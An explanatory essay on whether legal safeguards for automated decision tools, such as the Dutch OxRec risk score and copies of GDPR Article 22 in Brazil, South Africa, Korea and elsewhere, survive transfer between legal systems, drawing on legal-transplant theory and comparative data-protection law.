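# Do accountability safeguards for automated decision tools survive transfer between legal systems?

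## What has to travel with a decision tool?

An automated decision tool is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person. It can be as simple as a short list of fixed rules or as complex as a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Courts, welfare offices, tax agencies and probation services use such tools. Public bodies often take them from other countries, and legislatures often do the same with the rules for controlling them. These rules, called safeguards, let people understand, check, challenge or reverse a decision. A safeguard that works in the legal system it comes from (the originating system) may not work in the one that adopts it (the receiving system).

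This example follows an invented man through the real procedure for advising a judge on a sentence in the Netherlands in 2024. A probation officer interviewed him, spoke to people who knew him, looked up his record and wrote a report for the judge. Near the end of that work, the officer answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about him, including his age, earlier convictions, schooling, income, neighbourhood, drinking and drug use. A program called OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) used the answers to estimate how likely he was to offend again. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), includes a made-up sample result. It gives a 25% chance of any new offence within one year and 36% within two, and a 5% and 7% chance of a violent offence over the same periods. The general risk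 is labelled "medium" because 36% lies between the cut-offs of 30% and 50%, and the risk of violence is labelled "low", which means under 10%.

The software copied the result into the officer's report automatically. The report then went to the man himself, the prosecutor and the judge, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Researchers at Oxford University had derived the formula from the records of 37,100 prisoners in Sweden and later adjusted it for the Netherlands. The probation services paused OxRec on 12 February 2026 and planned to bring it back after repairs, as the justice ministry told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Many things have to be in place before anyone corrects a figure that is wrong about this man.

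### Four kinds of tool

The tools that courts and agencies borrow fall roughly into four kinds, and they enter a case at different points.

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of decision tool. People decide on the rules, and a programmer writes a program that applies them to everybody, for example by stopping payments to anyone whose income is over a limit. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), gives the example of a factory where a system monitors each worker's productivity and uses that data to set their pay for the shift. A tool like this tends to come at the end of the process, because its result is the decision. Fixed rules can also inform a human judgement. Dutch probation officers use STATIC-99R, a list of ten questions, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Most of the questions are worth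 zero or one point, and an officer could check the total by hand. A total of one or less means low risk, and six or more means high risk.

A statistical risk score such as OxRec takes its weights from past cases, not from anyone's judgment about what each factor should count for. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the OxRec total and being a woman subtracts 1.364. These weights come from a Cox regression, which models how quickly an event tends to happen, and each one works as an exponent. Drug misuse therefore multiplies the estimated rate of violent reoffending by e^0.4117, or about 1.5, and being a woman multiplies it by e^−1.364, or about 0.26. Officials usually receive risk scores as advice during a case, before they decide on bail, a sentence or an investigation.

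A text classifier sorts documents into categories, using either word lists or examples that people have already labelled. A court might run one on incoming petitions, before any judge reads them, to find those that are urgent or resemble earlier cases. The classifier affects which cases get attention and when, so a petitioner may never see anything that looks like a decision.

A language model learns from a very large amount of text how writing tends to continue, and uses this to reply to requests in prose. A judge or clerk can use one at any point in a case to summarise the file, look up a point of law or draft the reasons for a judgment, and the case file may not show that they did. A model can also word its answer to the same question differently on different days, whereas a sum done by hand gives the same result each time.

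The kind of tool matters legally as well as practically. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, covers only tools that meet its definition of AI. Dutch probation managers argued that OxRec did not, since it does not keep learning once in use. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid disagreed, partly because the formula's weights came from data, and classed OxRec as high-risk AI. It put STATIC-99R, which is used in the same office and also estimates reoffending, outside the Act because people had devised the scoring rules. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, by Dutch lawyers, has since used OxRec as its example to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins.

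### The safeguards, in the order a person meets them

The man first needs notice that a tool played a part in his case. The Dutch procedure at least gave him that, because the report he received included the score. If the tool were a classifier at the intake desk or a chatbot on a clerk's second screen, he would have no way to tell that it had been used.

Then he needs an explanation of how the tool reached its result, with enough detail for him to spot a mistake. Perhaps the officer ticked the box for drug misuse because of an old police note, although the man has been clean for six years. A copy of the thirteen answers would be enough for him to find that mistake. To argue that the weight for drug misuse is wrong for people like him, he would need the formula, a study of how well it predicts, and probably a statistician.

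In human review, a person with the power to depart from a tool's output examines it. Departing from the tool's recommendation is called an override. Dutch officers could override OxRec if they gave reasons. European guidelines ask for more than a token gesture, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the test: the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The main threat to this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control the system. Workload probably adds to the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*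 (2010) links complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, to conditions in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in a busy court.

Contestation means that the person affected by a decision challenges it with their own evidence and has it looked at afresh. Contestability is their practical ability to do this, which may be much more limited than their formal right. An appeal takes the decision to a separate body, normally a court, that can reverse it.

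Legislation often bundles several safeguards together. Since 5 February 2026 the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has required organisations that take significant decisions by purely automated means to give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These requirements do not include appeal to a court, which has to come from elsewhere in the legal system.

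Each safeguard depends on the one before it. People who do not know about the score will not ask how it works, and without an explanation they can tell a reviewer little except that the score seems unfair. The reviewer needs the explanation too, because an officer who cannot see which answers raised the score has no good basis for departing from it. If no reviewer has the power to change the result, a challenge only runs the same data through the same program again. An appeal court generally works from the record of the earlier stages, so if they left no record, the court has only the score and the denial to review.

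The one partial exception is in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies let an organisation skip all four measures for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and has a meaningful part in doing so. Human review can therefore happen without notice, but the affected person cannot tell whether it did.

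Each of these safeguards also depends on other rules or institutions. Notice requires a duty to record the tool's use in the file. An explanation requires disclosure rules strong enough to get a formula out of a supplier who would prefer to keep it secret. To contest a result, a defendant needs a lawyer, which for most defendants means legal aid, and the lawyer needs to understand a percentage well enough to challenge it. An appeal is worth little unless the judges are independent of the body whose tool is in question. Some faults also show up only across many cases. To study OxRec, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid analysed the source code, interviewed staff and obtained figures on more than 43,500 uses a year. A defendant sees only his own result, so finding errors that run through thousands of cases requires a regulator with access to the software.

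### When a person takes part in the decision

A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. Most data-protection rights apply however a decision is made, but the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result apply only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London's local councils, distinguishes two roles for human review. Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and the organisation may also have a duty to provide it under data protection law. An organisation that adds a person to the process can therefore cause the rights to obtain intervention and contest the result to no longer apply.

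Much then depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The ICO asks whether somebody reviews the result before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it, or merely applies it. Under the UK statute, one must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and the government can declare by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. The statute sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely" automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, apparently even if nobody uses it.

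Human involvement can affect whether a tool is legal at all, as well as whether someone has a right to complain. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, OxRec appears at first to fall under this ban but does not, because the officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. That argument would be weaker if officers simply followed the score. In the example, both the officer and the judge come between the formula and the man's sentence, so on the ordinary reading the decision is not solely automated and he has to rely on criminal procedure.

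### What moves

Sometimes only the tool moves between legal systems. Dutch probation took OxRec from abroad and fitted it into Dutch procedure, under Dutch and European law. The safeguards in such a transfer are local and may be sound, but they were not designed for this tool, and the people who know its weak points live elsewhere. A tool may also come from more than one country, as OxRec does, with its English authors and Swedish data.

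Sometimes a legislature copies only the rule, such as another country's right to human intervention, and applies it to whatever tools its own agencies use. Those agencies may use locally made software or have no automated tools yet. Lawyers call a rule or institution taken from one legal system into another a legal transplant, and they have long disagreed about how well transplants work. The wording is easy to copy, but the regulator's staff, the legal aid budget and the habits of judges do not come with it.

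Sometimes a legal system imports both a tool and the rules for using it, and the two may come from different places. A court might adopt an American language model along with guidance for judges based on a European original. The rules may then not fit the tool. A duty to disclose the factors behind a result makes sense for a score with thirteen inputs, but it is hard to say what compliance would look like for a language model that writes a paragraph and could have written a different one.

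### Survival in text, in use and in effect

A safeguard can survive transfer in three ways. It survives in text if the receiving system's law contains it, in use if people invoke it, and in effect if it gets wrong decisions corrected.

Suppose a country copies another's right to have a person reconsider any solely automated decision, nearly word for word, into its own law. Its welfare agency later uses a program to stop 40,000 payments in a year, 3,000 of them by mistake. The letters give a reference number but don't mention the program. Twelve people ask for a review, most of them because a local charity knows the law. The clerk who handles the requests sees the same record the program used, has no authority to change it, and confirms all twelve decisions. The safeguard has survived in text but failed in use, because people requested reviews of only three in every ten thousand decisions,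 and in effect, because none of the 3,000 mistakes was corrected.

If the clerk could instead reopen the record and reversed ten of the twelve contested decisions, the agency could report that 83% of reviews succeed, but it would have corrected only ten of 3,000 mistakes, or a third of one per cent. The success rate among people who complain is a poor measure of survival in effect. Measuring that requires the number of wrong decisions, including those nobody contested, which someone has to estimate by checking a sample of everything the program decided.

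The tests can also give conflicting results in other ways. There might be few requests because the tool rarely errs. A safeguard can work without special legal text if judges on an ordinary appeal are willing to throw out a bad score under the general rules of evidence.

Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, and sometimes it cannot be established afterwards. After the inspectorate found faults in the Dutch OxRec software, a member of parliament asked whether they had led to wrong decisions. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary answered that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed officers' advice, let alone court decisions, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. The software showed officers the score and immediately asked for their final judgement. If it had also asked for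 their estimate before showing the score, the two could at least be compared.

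## What does research on borrowed law predict?

Lawmakers have copied foreign rules for thousands of years, and scholars of comparative law have argued since the 1970s about what happens to a rule when another legal system adopts it. Most of their examples come from contract law and civil codes, but the debate also applies to safeguards for automated decision tools, because the sides disagree about what it takes for a rule to survive.

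### Three views of a borrowed rule

The legal historian Alan Watson was optimistic about borrowed law. In *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974), he denied that a society's laws usually grow out of that society. Much of his evidence was Roman law, which lawyers across Europe adopted centuries after Roman society had ended. He thought a lawmaker could borrow a rule successfully without knowing or even caring how it worked where it came from. His explanation was that lawyers need authority for what they do, so they would rather cite a respected foreign text than admit to inventing something. Late in his career he put it more bluntly: "Borrowing is much easier than thinking" (quoted in Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*).

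Pierre Legrand's objection is that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning lawyers give them, which comes from their training, their habits of argument and a shared history that is not in the text. When the text moves to another legal system, lawyers there give it their own meaning, so the same words become a different rule. Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, concluded that at best "a meaningless form of words" can cross a border. Legrand (1996), in *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging*, had made a similar case about the European Union's member states, accepting that their rules were growing more alike but arguing that the underlying ways of thinking were not.

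Watson and Legrand disagreed less than the titles of their works suggest. Watson agreed that a copied rule works differently in its new legal system. He thought the point banal, since even within one country a ban on cocaine means something different to a poor street dealer than to a recreational user. They disagreed about whether the difference is big enough to say that the rule has not been transferred at all.

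In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) thought both of them had asked the wrong question, and used good faith as his example. A 1993 EU directive, which Britain turned into regulations the next year, made a term in a consumer contract unfair if it created a significant imbalance "contrary to the requirement of good faith". English judges had dismissed a duty of good faith in 1992 as "unworkable in practice". Teubner expected English law neither to reject the foreign principle nor to absorb it, the two outcomes commentators were considering. German judges and professors had spent most of a century developing good faith into a tight system of abstract doctrines. English judges reason from the facts of cases, so he predicted that they would work out separate answers for landlords and tenants, doctors and patients, and carriers and shippers, and that English contract law would itself change under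 the strain. He called such a rule an irritant because it sets off a series of changes that nobody planned.

Otto Kahn-Freund, whose 1973 lecture in London began the dispute with Watson, compared borrowing some rules to fitting a new carburettor and borrowing others to transplanting living tissue. Teubner attributed the difference to how closely a rule is tied to something outside the law, such as politics, the economy or a technology. A closely tied rule will not work until the other field changes too. On that reasoning, a duty to mention the software in a decision letter should transfer fairly well, but a duty to have an official reconsider the result should transfer badly, because it depends on how an office staffs, trains and disciplines its officials.

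The French civil code of 1804 is a good test of all three views because many countries copied it nearly word for word. One article concerned damage caused by things in a person's custody. French courts used it to build a broad system of strict liability, under which a person pays even when not at fault. Italian and Dutch courts had the same article but did not build such a system. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, adds that courts abroad often kept closer to the letter of the code than French courts did. Legrand is right here that the same words became different rules, but the change happened mainly in France. Anyone who compares a copied safeguard with the original therefore has to specify which version of the original they mean.

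In the earlier example, a welfare agency's country copied a right to have a person reconsider automated decisions. On Watson's view, the transplant is complete once the right is part of the receiving system's law, whatever the agency does next. He would expect this kind of survival, survival in text, to be common. Legrand would want to know what officials and judges understand by "reconsider". If it means a fresh look by someone free to disagree in one country, and a check that the clerk followed procedure in the other, then for him the safeguard has not transferred at all. Oddly, a copied right that corrected thousands of mistakes in some unforeseen local way would still fail his standard, because it would no longer be the same right.

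Teubner would look at what else changed. An agency might switch to a simpler tool that it can explain, or add an official who nominally makes the final decision so that the right no longer applies. His account comes closest to what matters to the person affected, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong because almost any difference in outcome fits it.

### Forty-nine countries

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) used statistics to try to settle part of the debate over borrowed law, which others had argued from selected examples. They reasoned that people use a law when they understand it and it suits their affairs. Once they use it, they want courts that enforce it, and lawyers and judges develop it in response. If a law means little to the people who live under it, they argued, that demand doesn't develop and the courts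 stay weak. They call this the transplant effect.

They sorted 49 countries by how each got its first comprehensive modern legal system, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten had developed their own and count as origins: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 39 had taken theirs from abroad. These count as "receptive" if they adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if their people already knew its basic principles. Eleven were receptive and 28 were not.

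In this research, Japan is the model of adaptation. It brought in Western law piecemeal through its courts, drafted codes based on French law, then switched to German models and left room for local custom. Adaptation may involve few changes to the text, but it requires an informed choice between alternatives. Colombia, by contrast, copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. The drafters left out a rule, then usual in Europe, that the state must approve new corporations. Reformers put it back at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it. Familiarity mostly describes places such as Australia and Canada, where settlers brought English law with them and took power from the people already living there.

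The outcome, legality, is a weighted sum of five survey scores from between 1980 and 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten: the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, a low risk that the government will seize property, and a low risk that it will repudiate a contract. The scores were combined because countries that score well on one tend to score well on the others (the average correlation is 0.8). Legality averages 16.05 across the 49 countries, with a standard deviation of 4.32.

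They then estimated how legality varies with how a country received its law, whether it belongs to the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and its legal family. A legal family is a group of systems with a common ancestor, such as English common law or French civil law. They dropped variables that made no clear difference one by one, leaving three. Being an unreceptive transplant lowers legality by 3.02 points, or 70% of a standard deviation. French legal ancestry lowers it by 2.06 points, or 48% of a standard deviation, and OECD membership raises it by 4.27 points. Receptive transplants did about as well as origins.

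The equation gives fitted values for three countries that have since brought foreign decision tools into their justice systems. These values are estimates, not the countries' actual scores.

| Part of the equation of Berkowitz and colleagues | Netherlands | Pakistan | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.73 | 16.73 | 16.73 |
| Unreceptive transplant | 0 | −3.02 | −3.02 |
| French legal family | −2.06 | 0 | −2.06 |
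| OECD member | +4.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted legality | 18.94 | 13.71 | 11.65 |

The way a country received foreign law had no separate effect on income, but unreceptive borrowing lowered income by reducing legality. If Colombia had been receptive, its national income per head in 1994 would have been an estimated $3,785 instead of $1,400.

### How much the study can bear

Berkowitz and colleagues' result held up in several tests. When they recoded doubtful cases, treating Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, the estimated loss rose from 3.02 points to 3.47. When they used a different set of survey scores from 1997–98, the loss grew to 87% of a standard deviation, while the effect of French ancestry shrank to 35%.

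The evidence convincingly shows that legal family alone cannot explain the differences between countries. It is weaker for the headline finding that the way a country received its law matters more than its legal family. The two estimated effects, 3.02 and 2.06, differ by only about one standard error of the larger estimate, so the main test safely supports only the conclusion that both matter.

OECD membership is a bigger problem. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the organisation at the start of 1994 (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey), while all but three of the other 21 did (Argentina, Chile and Israel). Receptive countries and OECD members are therefore nearly the same group in this sample, and once the equation controls for membership, the estimate of the transplant effect depends heavily on those seven exceptions. The paper suggests that bad reception may itself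 have kept countries out of the OECD, which would make the true effect larger. Something else, such as wealth or a long history of stable government, may also have produced good reception, OECD membership and the outcome being measured.

The study also cannot separate the effect of adapting a law from the effect of already being familiar with it, because a single yes-or-no variable covers both. Five of the eleven receptive countries qualify by familiarity alone, and Italy and the Netherlands qualify on both grounds, so the evidence that adapting an unfamiliar law is enough comes only from Japan, Argentina, Chile and Israel. Familiarity's own effect is hard to isolate too, because settlers brought money, schools and government along with their law, and any of these might have produced good courts.

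The coding also depends on judgement. Around 2000, the authors judged whether officials a century or more earlier had made an informed choice, and they knew which countries had since prospered. The paper also contains small errors, such as classifying Sri Lanka as a French-law country in the text and an English-law one in the tables.

For anyone interested in safeguards, the most serious limit is the outcome studied, legality, which is a general impression of a country's institutions. Two of its five parts concern risks to investors, and it does not measure whether a person can find out about a risk score or get one corrected. The Netherlands counts as receptive on both grounds and has a high fitted score, yet its own inspectorate found faults in the software behind OxRec, and the government could not say afterwards whether the faults had changed any decisions. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt warns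 that lawyers and economists misread each other's work on legal borrowing, which can lead to bad advice on legal reform. Using a country's legality score to predict how one safeguard will work in one office would be a mistake of this kind.

### Why countries copy

Countries choose which laws to borrow partly out of habit. Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, studied company law in 32 poorer or less influential countries after the end of colonial rule. He searched textbooks and the drafting histories of statutes for foreign citations, copied passages and foreign-trained authors. The old patterns of influence persisted. Commonwealth lawyers drew on other common-law countries and hardly ever on civil-law sources, and French-speaking Africa looked to France, while Latin American lawyers drew on both traditions. Students and legal aid projects mostly followed the same patterns,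 though American projects ranged more widely. Spamann cautions that citing a foreign textbook does not show that the foreign law shaped the substance of the local rule.

His findings make it harder to show that familiarity helps borrowed rules succeed. Countries usually borrow from legal systems their lawyers already know, so successful borrowing from familiar systems may be common partly because borrowing from unfamiliar ones is rare.

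Habit cannot explain why a country would adopt a rule that works against its own interests. Morin and Gold, in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, studied this problem in intellectual property law, where poorer countries generally gain from weaker protection because foreigners own most of the patents and copyrights. They scored 121 developing countries each year from 1995 to 2008, from zero to nine, by how many American-style rules each had adopted beyond what the World Trade Organization (WTO) required. Honduras, for instance, protected copyright for 75 years when the WTO required only 50. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries should not distort it.

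American trade threats worked at first. Between 1995 and 1999, a country's score rose by about 0.4 points when the United States put it on a watch list for weak intellectual property protection, and by 0.3 when the United States reviewed its duty-free access to the American market. In 1999 a WTO panel ruled that the United States could not suspend trade concessions on its own authority. After that, the watch list had no clear effect, and a review of duty-free access was associated with a fall of 0.6, possibly because governments gained support at home by resisting.

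Trade agreements replaced threats. Signing one with the United States was associated with a rise of 1.8 points between 2000 and 2008, more than any threat had achieved. Countries also moved towards the rules of their strictest neighbour, probably to attract investors. Each training event run by American officials and companies added only about 0.01 points, but a country might receive a hundred of them. Morin and Gold suggest that officials who sign a treaty and attend the courses come to believe in the rules and eventually forget that they were pushed.

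These results concern only the text of laws. Morin and Gold say they did not measure how courts interpreted the new laws or whether anybody enforced them. Laws adopted under pressure can take hold in practice. Napoleon's armies carried the French civil code into the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and parts of Germany, and in Poland it applied in French, without a translation. Most countries kept the code or a version of it after his defeat. Graziadei attributes this to a shared background in Roman law, loose wording that left room for local practice, and the freedom to drop unwelcome parts, such as the articles on divorce.

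Berkowitz and colleagues also classify Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands as receptive, although they received French law through conquest. Japan counts as receptive too, although it reformed under foreign pressure, while Colombia, which copied voluntarily, does not. In their data, what people did with a law after it arrived seems to matter more than whether they had chosen it.

An imposed or borrowed rule can also last because powerful people have a use for it, and that use may be a bad one. In 1860 British rulers in India made "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" a crime under section 377 of the Indian Penal Code. Before that, sex between men might have brought disapproval or perhaps a small fine. Other colonies adopted the section, Malaysia and Singapore widened it, and many countries kept it after independence. Prosecutors often could not prove the act, so the law worked largely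 as a general threat against a minority. A government might similarly import a risk score to make a policy against an unpopular group look scientific, and copy a weak safeguard along with it to deflect criticism.

### Three predictions for decision tools

A borrowed tool or safeguard should correct more wrong decisions if officials in the receiving system study the alternatives, choose knowingly and fit it to local procedure than if they simply copy it. This prediction rests on a plausible argument and evidence from four countries, so evidence about particular tools could easily overturn it. The best test would be careful adaptation in a country with a poor general record, such as Colombia, whose Constitutional Court rebuilt an Argentine system. Success there would suggest that the work done on a tool can matter more than how the country got its legal system. The prediction would be weaker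 if courts and agencies that adapted a tool carefully missed as many errors as those that simply installed one.

Prior familiarity should also help, mainly by making people more likely to keep using a safeguard after it is transferred. People who already appeal against welfare or tax decisions have lawyers, charities and habits to draw on when a program starts making those decisions. Where ordinary appeals are rare, people have to learn both how to appeal and how to contest an algorithm's result. This can be tested by checking whether countries that already had a comparable remedy see more requests per automated decision. An American language model is a harder case, because a judge may know the language and legal tradition it was mostly trained on but not how it produces an answer. Familiarity with the law might then not help, or might even make judges too trusting.

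A rule that a country adopts under outside pressure should go unused. This is the least secure of the three predictions, because Napoleon's code and the Indian Penal Code count against it, and it probably holds only where nobody inside the country has a reason to invoke the rule. Copies of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right against solely automated decisions, are a fair test, because having a law close to the European one helps a country receive personal data from Europe. Few requests or court cases years later would fit the prediction but not confirm it, since Article 22 covers few decisions. Confirming it would require less use in countries that copied the article for trade than in countries that adopted the same wording by choice.

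## What changes when countries copy the right against automated decisions?

The right against automated decisions, now Article 22 of the GDPR, began in France partly as a reaction to foreign tools. In the 1970s a news report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link all the data the French state held on each citizen under a single identifier. The scandal led to a privacy law in 1978. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the legislators behind that law had also heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The systems they worried about were still a distant prospect in France.

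### The versions that travelled

Under the 1978 law, an automated profile could not be the "sole" basis for an administrative or private decision that judged a person's behaviour. For court decisions, parliament left out "sole", so a profile could not be a basis at all. A judge would therefore have broken the law by relying on a risk score together with other evidence, but a tax inspector would not.

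The European Commission used the weaker rule in its 1990 proposal for a data-protection directive, which covered administrative and private decisions and did not mention courts. In 1992 it explained that software's results have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight. This describes automation bias well, but the Commission's text applied only to decisions based solely on automatic processing, so it did not cover decisions made by a person who trusted the software too much.

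The 1995 directive required every member state to have such a rule. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by statute, provided the person had some protection, such as a chance to put their point of view. It did not mention a human reviewer or a right to contest the result. The GDPR added both in 2016. It also let organisations rely on a person's explicit consent, which the Commission had ruled out in the 1990s.

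Legislatures elsewhere copied different versions. Djeffal found that Morocco and Senegal had kept the French distinction, so their courts may not base decisions even on software that only supports a judge. Albania and Armenia stayed close to the 1995 directive, Mauritius matched its rule to the GDPR, and Mexico and Tunisia had no rule. Section 71 of South Africa's 2013 Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) also follows the 1995 directive closely, including its exception for contracts where the organisation has given the person what they asked for. Europe later strengthened its rule, but South Africans still have only the older right to make representations.

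The French-speaking countries fit Spamann's finding that lawyers borrow from countries that have long influenced theirs. An older copy of the right can also be stronger. For example, Senegal limits judges' use of software more strictly than the GDPR does in Spain.

Trade pressure is a limited explanation for why countries copy the right. The European Commission can declare a country's privacy law "adequate", which allows personal data to flow there freely. Japan received that status in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Neither had a specific rule on automated decisions in its general privacy law at the time, so the Commission had not made one a condition. South Korea added such a rule in 2023. In Latin America, non-binding standards probably mattered more than trade pressure. Future of Privacy Forum's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law* (2021), an account of an expert panel, describes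 standards that a network of Ibero-American regulators issued in 2017. They include an article very similar to Article 22, and legislators in the region take them into account.

### Seven laws compared

The table covers the main rule in each general data-protection law. Chile's rule is not yet operating.

| Law | What triggers it | Ban or right | Duty to explain | Human review | Right to contest | Exceptions for the state |
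|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated; legal or similarly significant effect | Ban, except for contract, statute or explicit consent | Yes, the logic involved | On request, though a statute may set other safeguards | Yes, with the same proviso | Statutes can authorise decisions; criminal justice has its own directive |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | Solely automated; affects the person's interests | Right to request a review | On request, subject to trade secrets | Not required | Only through the review | Public security, defence and criminal investigation |
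| South Africa, POPIA section 71 | Solely automated profile; legal or substantial effect | Ban, except for contract, statute or code of conduct | Enough about the logic to make representations, in contract cases | Not required | Representations only | Courts' judicial functions; much of criminal justice |
| China, PIPL Article 24 | Major effect on rights and interests; "solely" matters only for refusal | Right to refuse | On request | Not specified | Refusal, then a lawsuit | Covers state bodies, with special rules |
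| South Korea, PIPA Article 37-2 | Fully automated; significant effect on rights or duties | Right to refuse, except for consent, statute or contract | On request | One of the possible remedies | Through refusal | Automated administrative decisions |
| UK, after the 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement; legal or similarly significant effect | Allowed with safeguards; ban mainly for sensitive data | Information about the decision | On request | Yes | Looser rules for police and intelligence services |
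| Chile, Article 8 bis | "Based on" automated processing; legal or significant effect | Right to object and not to be subject to it, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Right to request a review | Separate rules for public bodies and the judiciary |

A ban and a right to refuse differ greatly in practice. The invented welfare agency in the first section stopped 40,000 payments, and only twelve people asked for a review. Under a ban, the agency needs a statute with safeguards before it stops the first payment, whereas under a right to refuse it can carry on until somebody objects and would have only twelve cases to deal with. European lawyers argued for years over which kind of rule Article 22 was, because "the right not to be subject to" a decision can be read either way. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in 2023, holding that the article is a ban in principle, which applies whether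 or not the person invokes it.

China and South Korea chose a right to refuse. Unless it has good reason not to, a Korean organisation that receives a refusal must drop the decision or take steps such as having a person redo it. The Korean right would not help the welfare claimants because it excludes automated decisions by administrative authorities. A separate administrative statute allows such decisions only where another law provides for them and the official has no discretion. That limit may be sensible, but it doesn't help someone whose record shows the wrong income.

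The UK started with the GDPR text but now permits solely automated decisions by default. Organisations there may make them on any lawful basis if they provide the four measures described earlier, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They no longer need a contract, a statute or consent before they automate, which mostly affects people who do not complain, since those who do are treated much as before.

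### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) originally gave people the right to request review "by a natural person" of decisions that software alone had made. Congress passed the law in July 2018, and President Michel Temer signed it in August. That December, before the law took effect, he deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into law.

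Brazil's Congress tried to restore human review in 2019 when it converted the decree into law. Its version required a human reviewer but directed the national data-protection authority to adjust the duty to an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, arguing that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would affect credit analysis and, in turn, inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand, so Brazilians can demand a review, but the statute does not require a human to do it. A company could run the same data through a second program and argue that it had complied.

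Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor in Brasília, told the 2021 panel that neither the meaning of "solely" in Brazil's law nor the depth of the review was clear. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (Furtado, 2025) describes the Brazilian authority's summary of 124 responses to a public consultation. Many respondents wanted human review, where the law requires it, to be more than symbolic, with a reviewer who can understand the decision and reverse it. The authority was still preparing its rules then, nearly seven years after Congress passed the law.

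This history makes it hard to reuse a system designed for Europe. Djeffal reads Article 22 as requiring whoever builds a system to work out, starting at the design stage, which measures will protect people's rights, with human review as only part of the minimum. Brazil's article lets people request a review after the decision but has no equivalent clause about suitable measures. A European bank might build its software to offer review only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. That filter would miss cases in Brazil, where a decision need only affect the person's interests to qualify for review. The bank might also rely on a customer's explicit consent to automate a decision that Article 22 would otherwise ban. Brazil has no such ban, and a customer who has consented can still ask for a review.

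The bank's European system would go beyond what Brazilian law requires by keeping a human reviewer. But Brazilian law also allows a company to withhold its criteria as a trade secret, and the authority may then audit the system for discrimination. Such an audit needs results broken down by group, which a reviewer who handles complaints one at a time does not produce. Copying the system into Brazil would therefore leave out some of what Brazilian law asks for and keep a reviewer whose role a cost-cutting manager could legally question.

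### When a person presses "confirm"

Most of these laws apply only when software alone makes the decision, which gives organizations an incentive to add a person. Suppose a lender's program rejects 300 applications a day, and the lender pays a clerk to open each file for twenty seconds and press "confirm", which takes 100 minutes a day. If this counts as human involvement, none of the 300 applicants can use Article 22 to demand a human reviewer or contest the result. An applicant who argues that the clerk's review is an empty formality has to prove it from time logs and override figures that only the lender holds.

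Lawyers disagree about how much the person involved must do. Djeffal describes one group that asks whether the person is qualified and competent, and another that asks whether they influenced the result. Others think it is enough that a human is accountable. The European Parliament tried to fix this in 2014 by proposing that the GDPR cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but "predominantly" was dropped in the negotiations.

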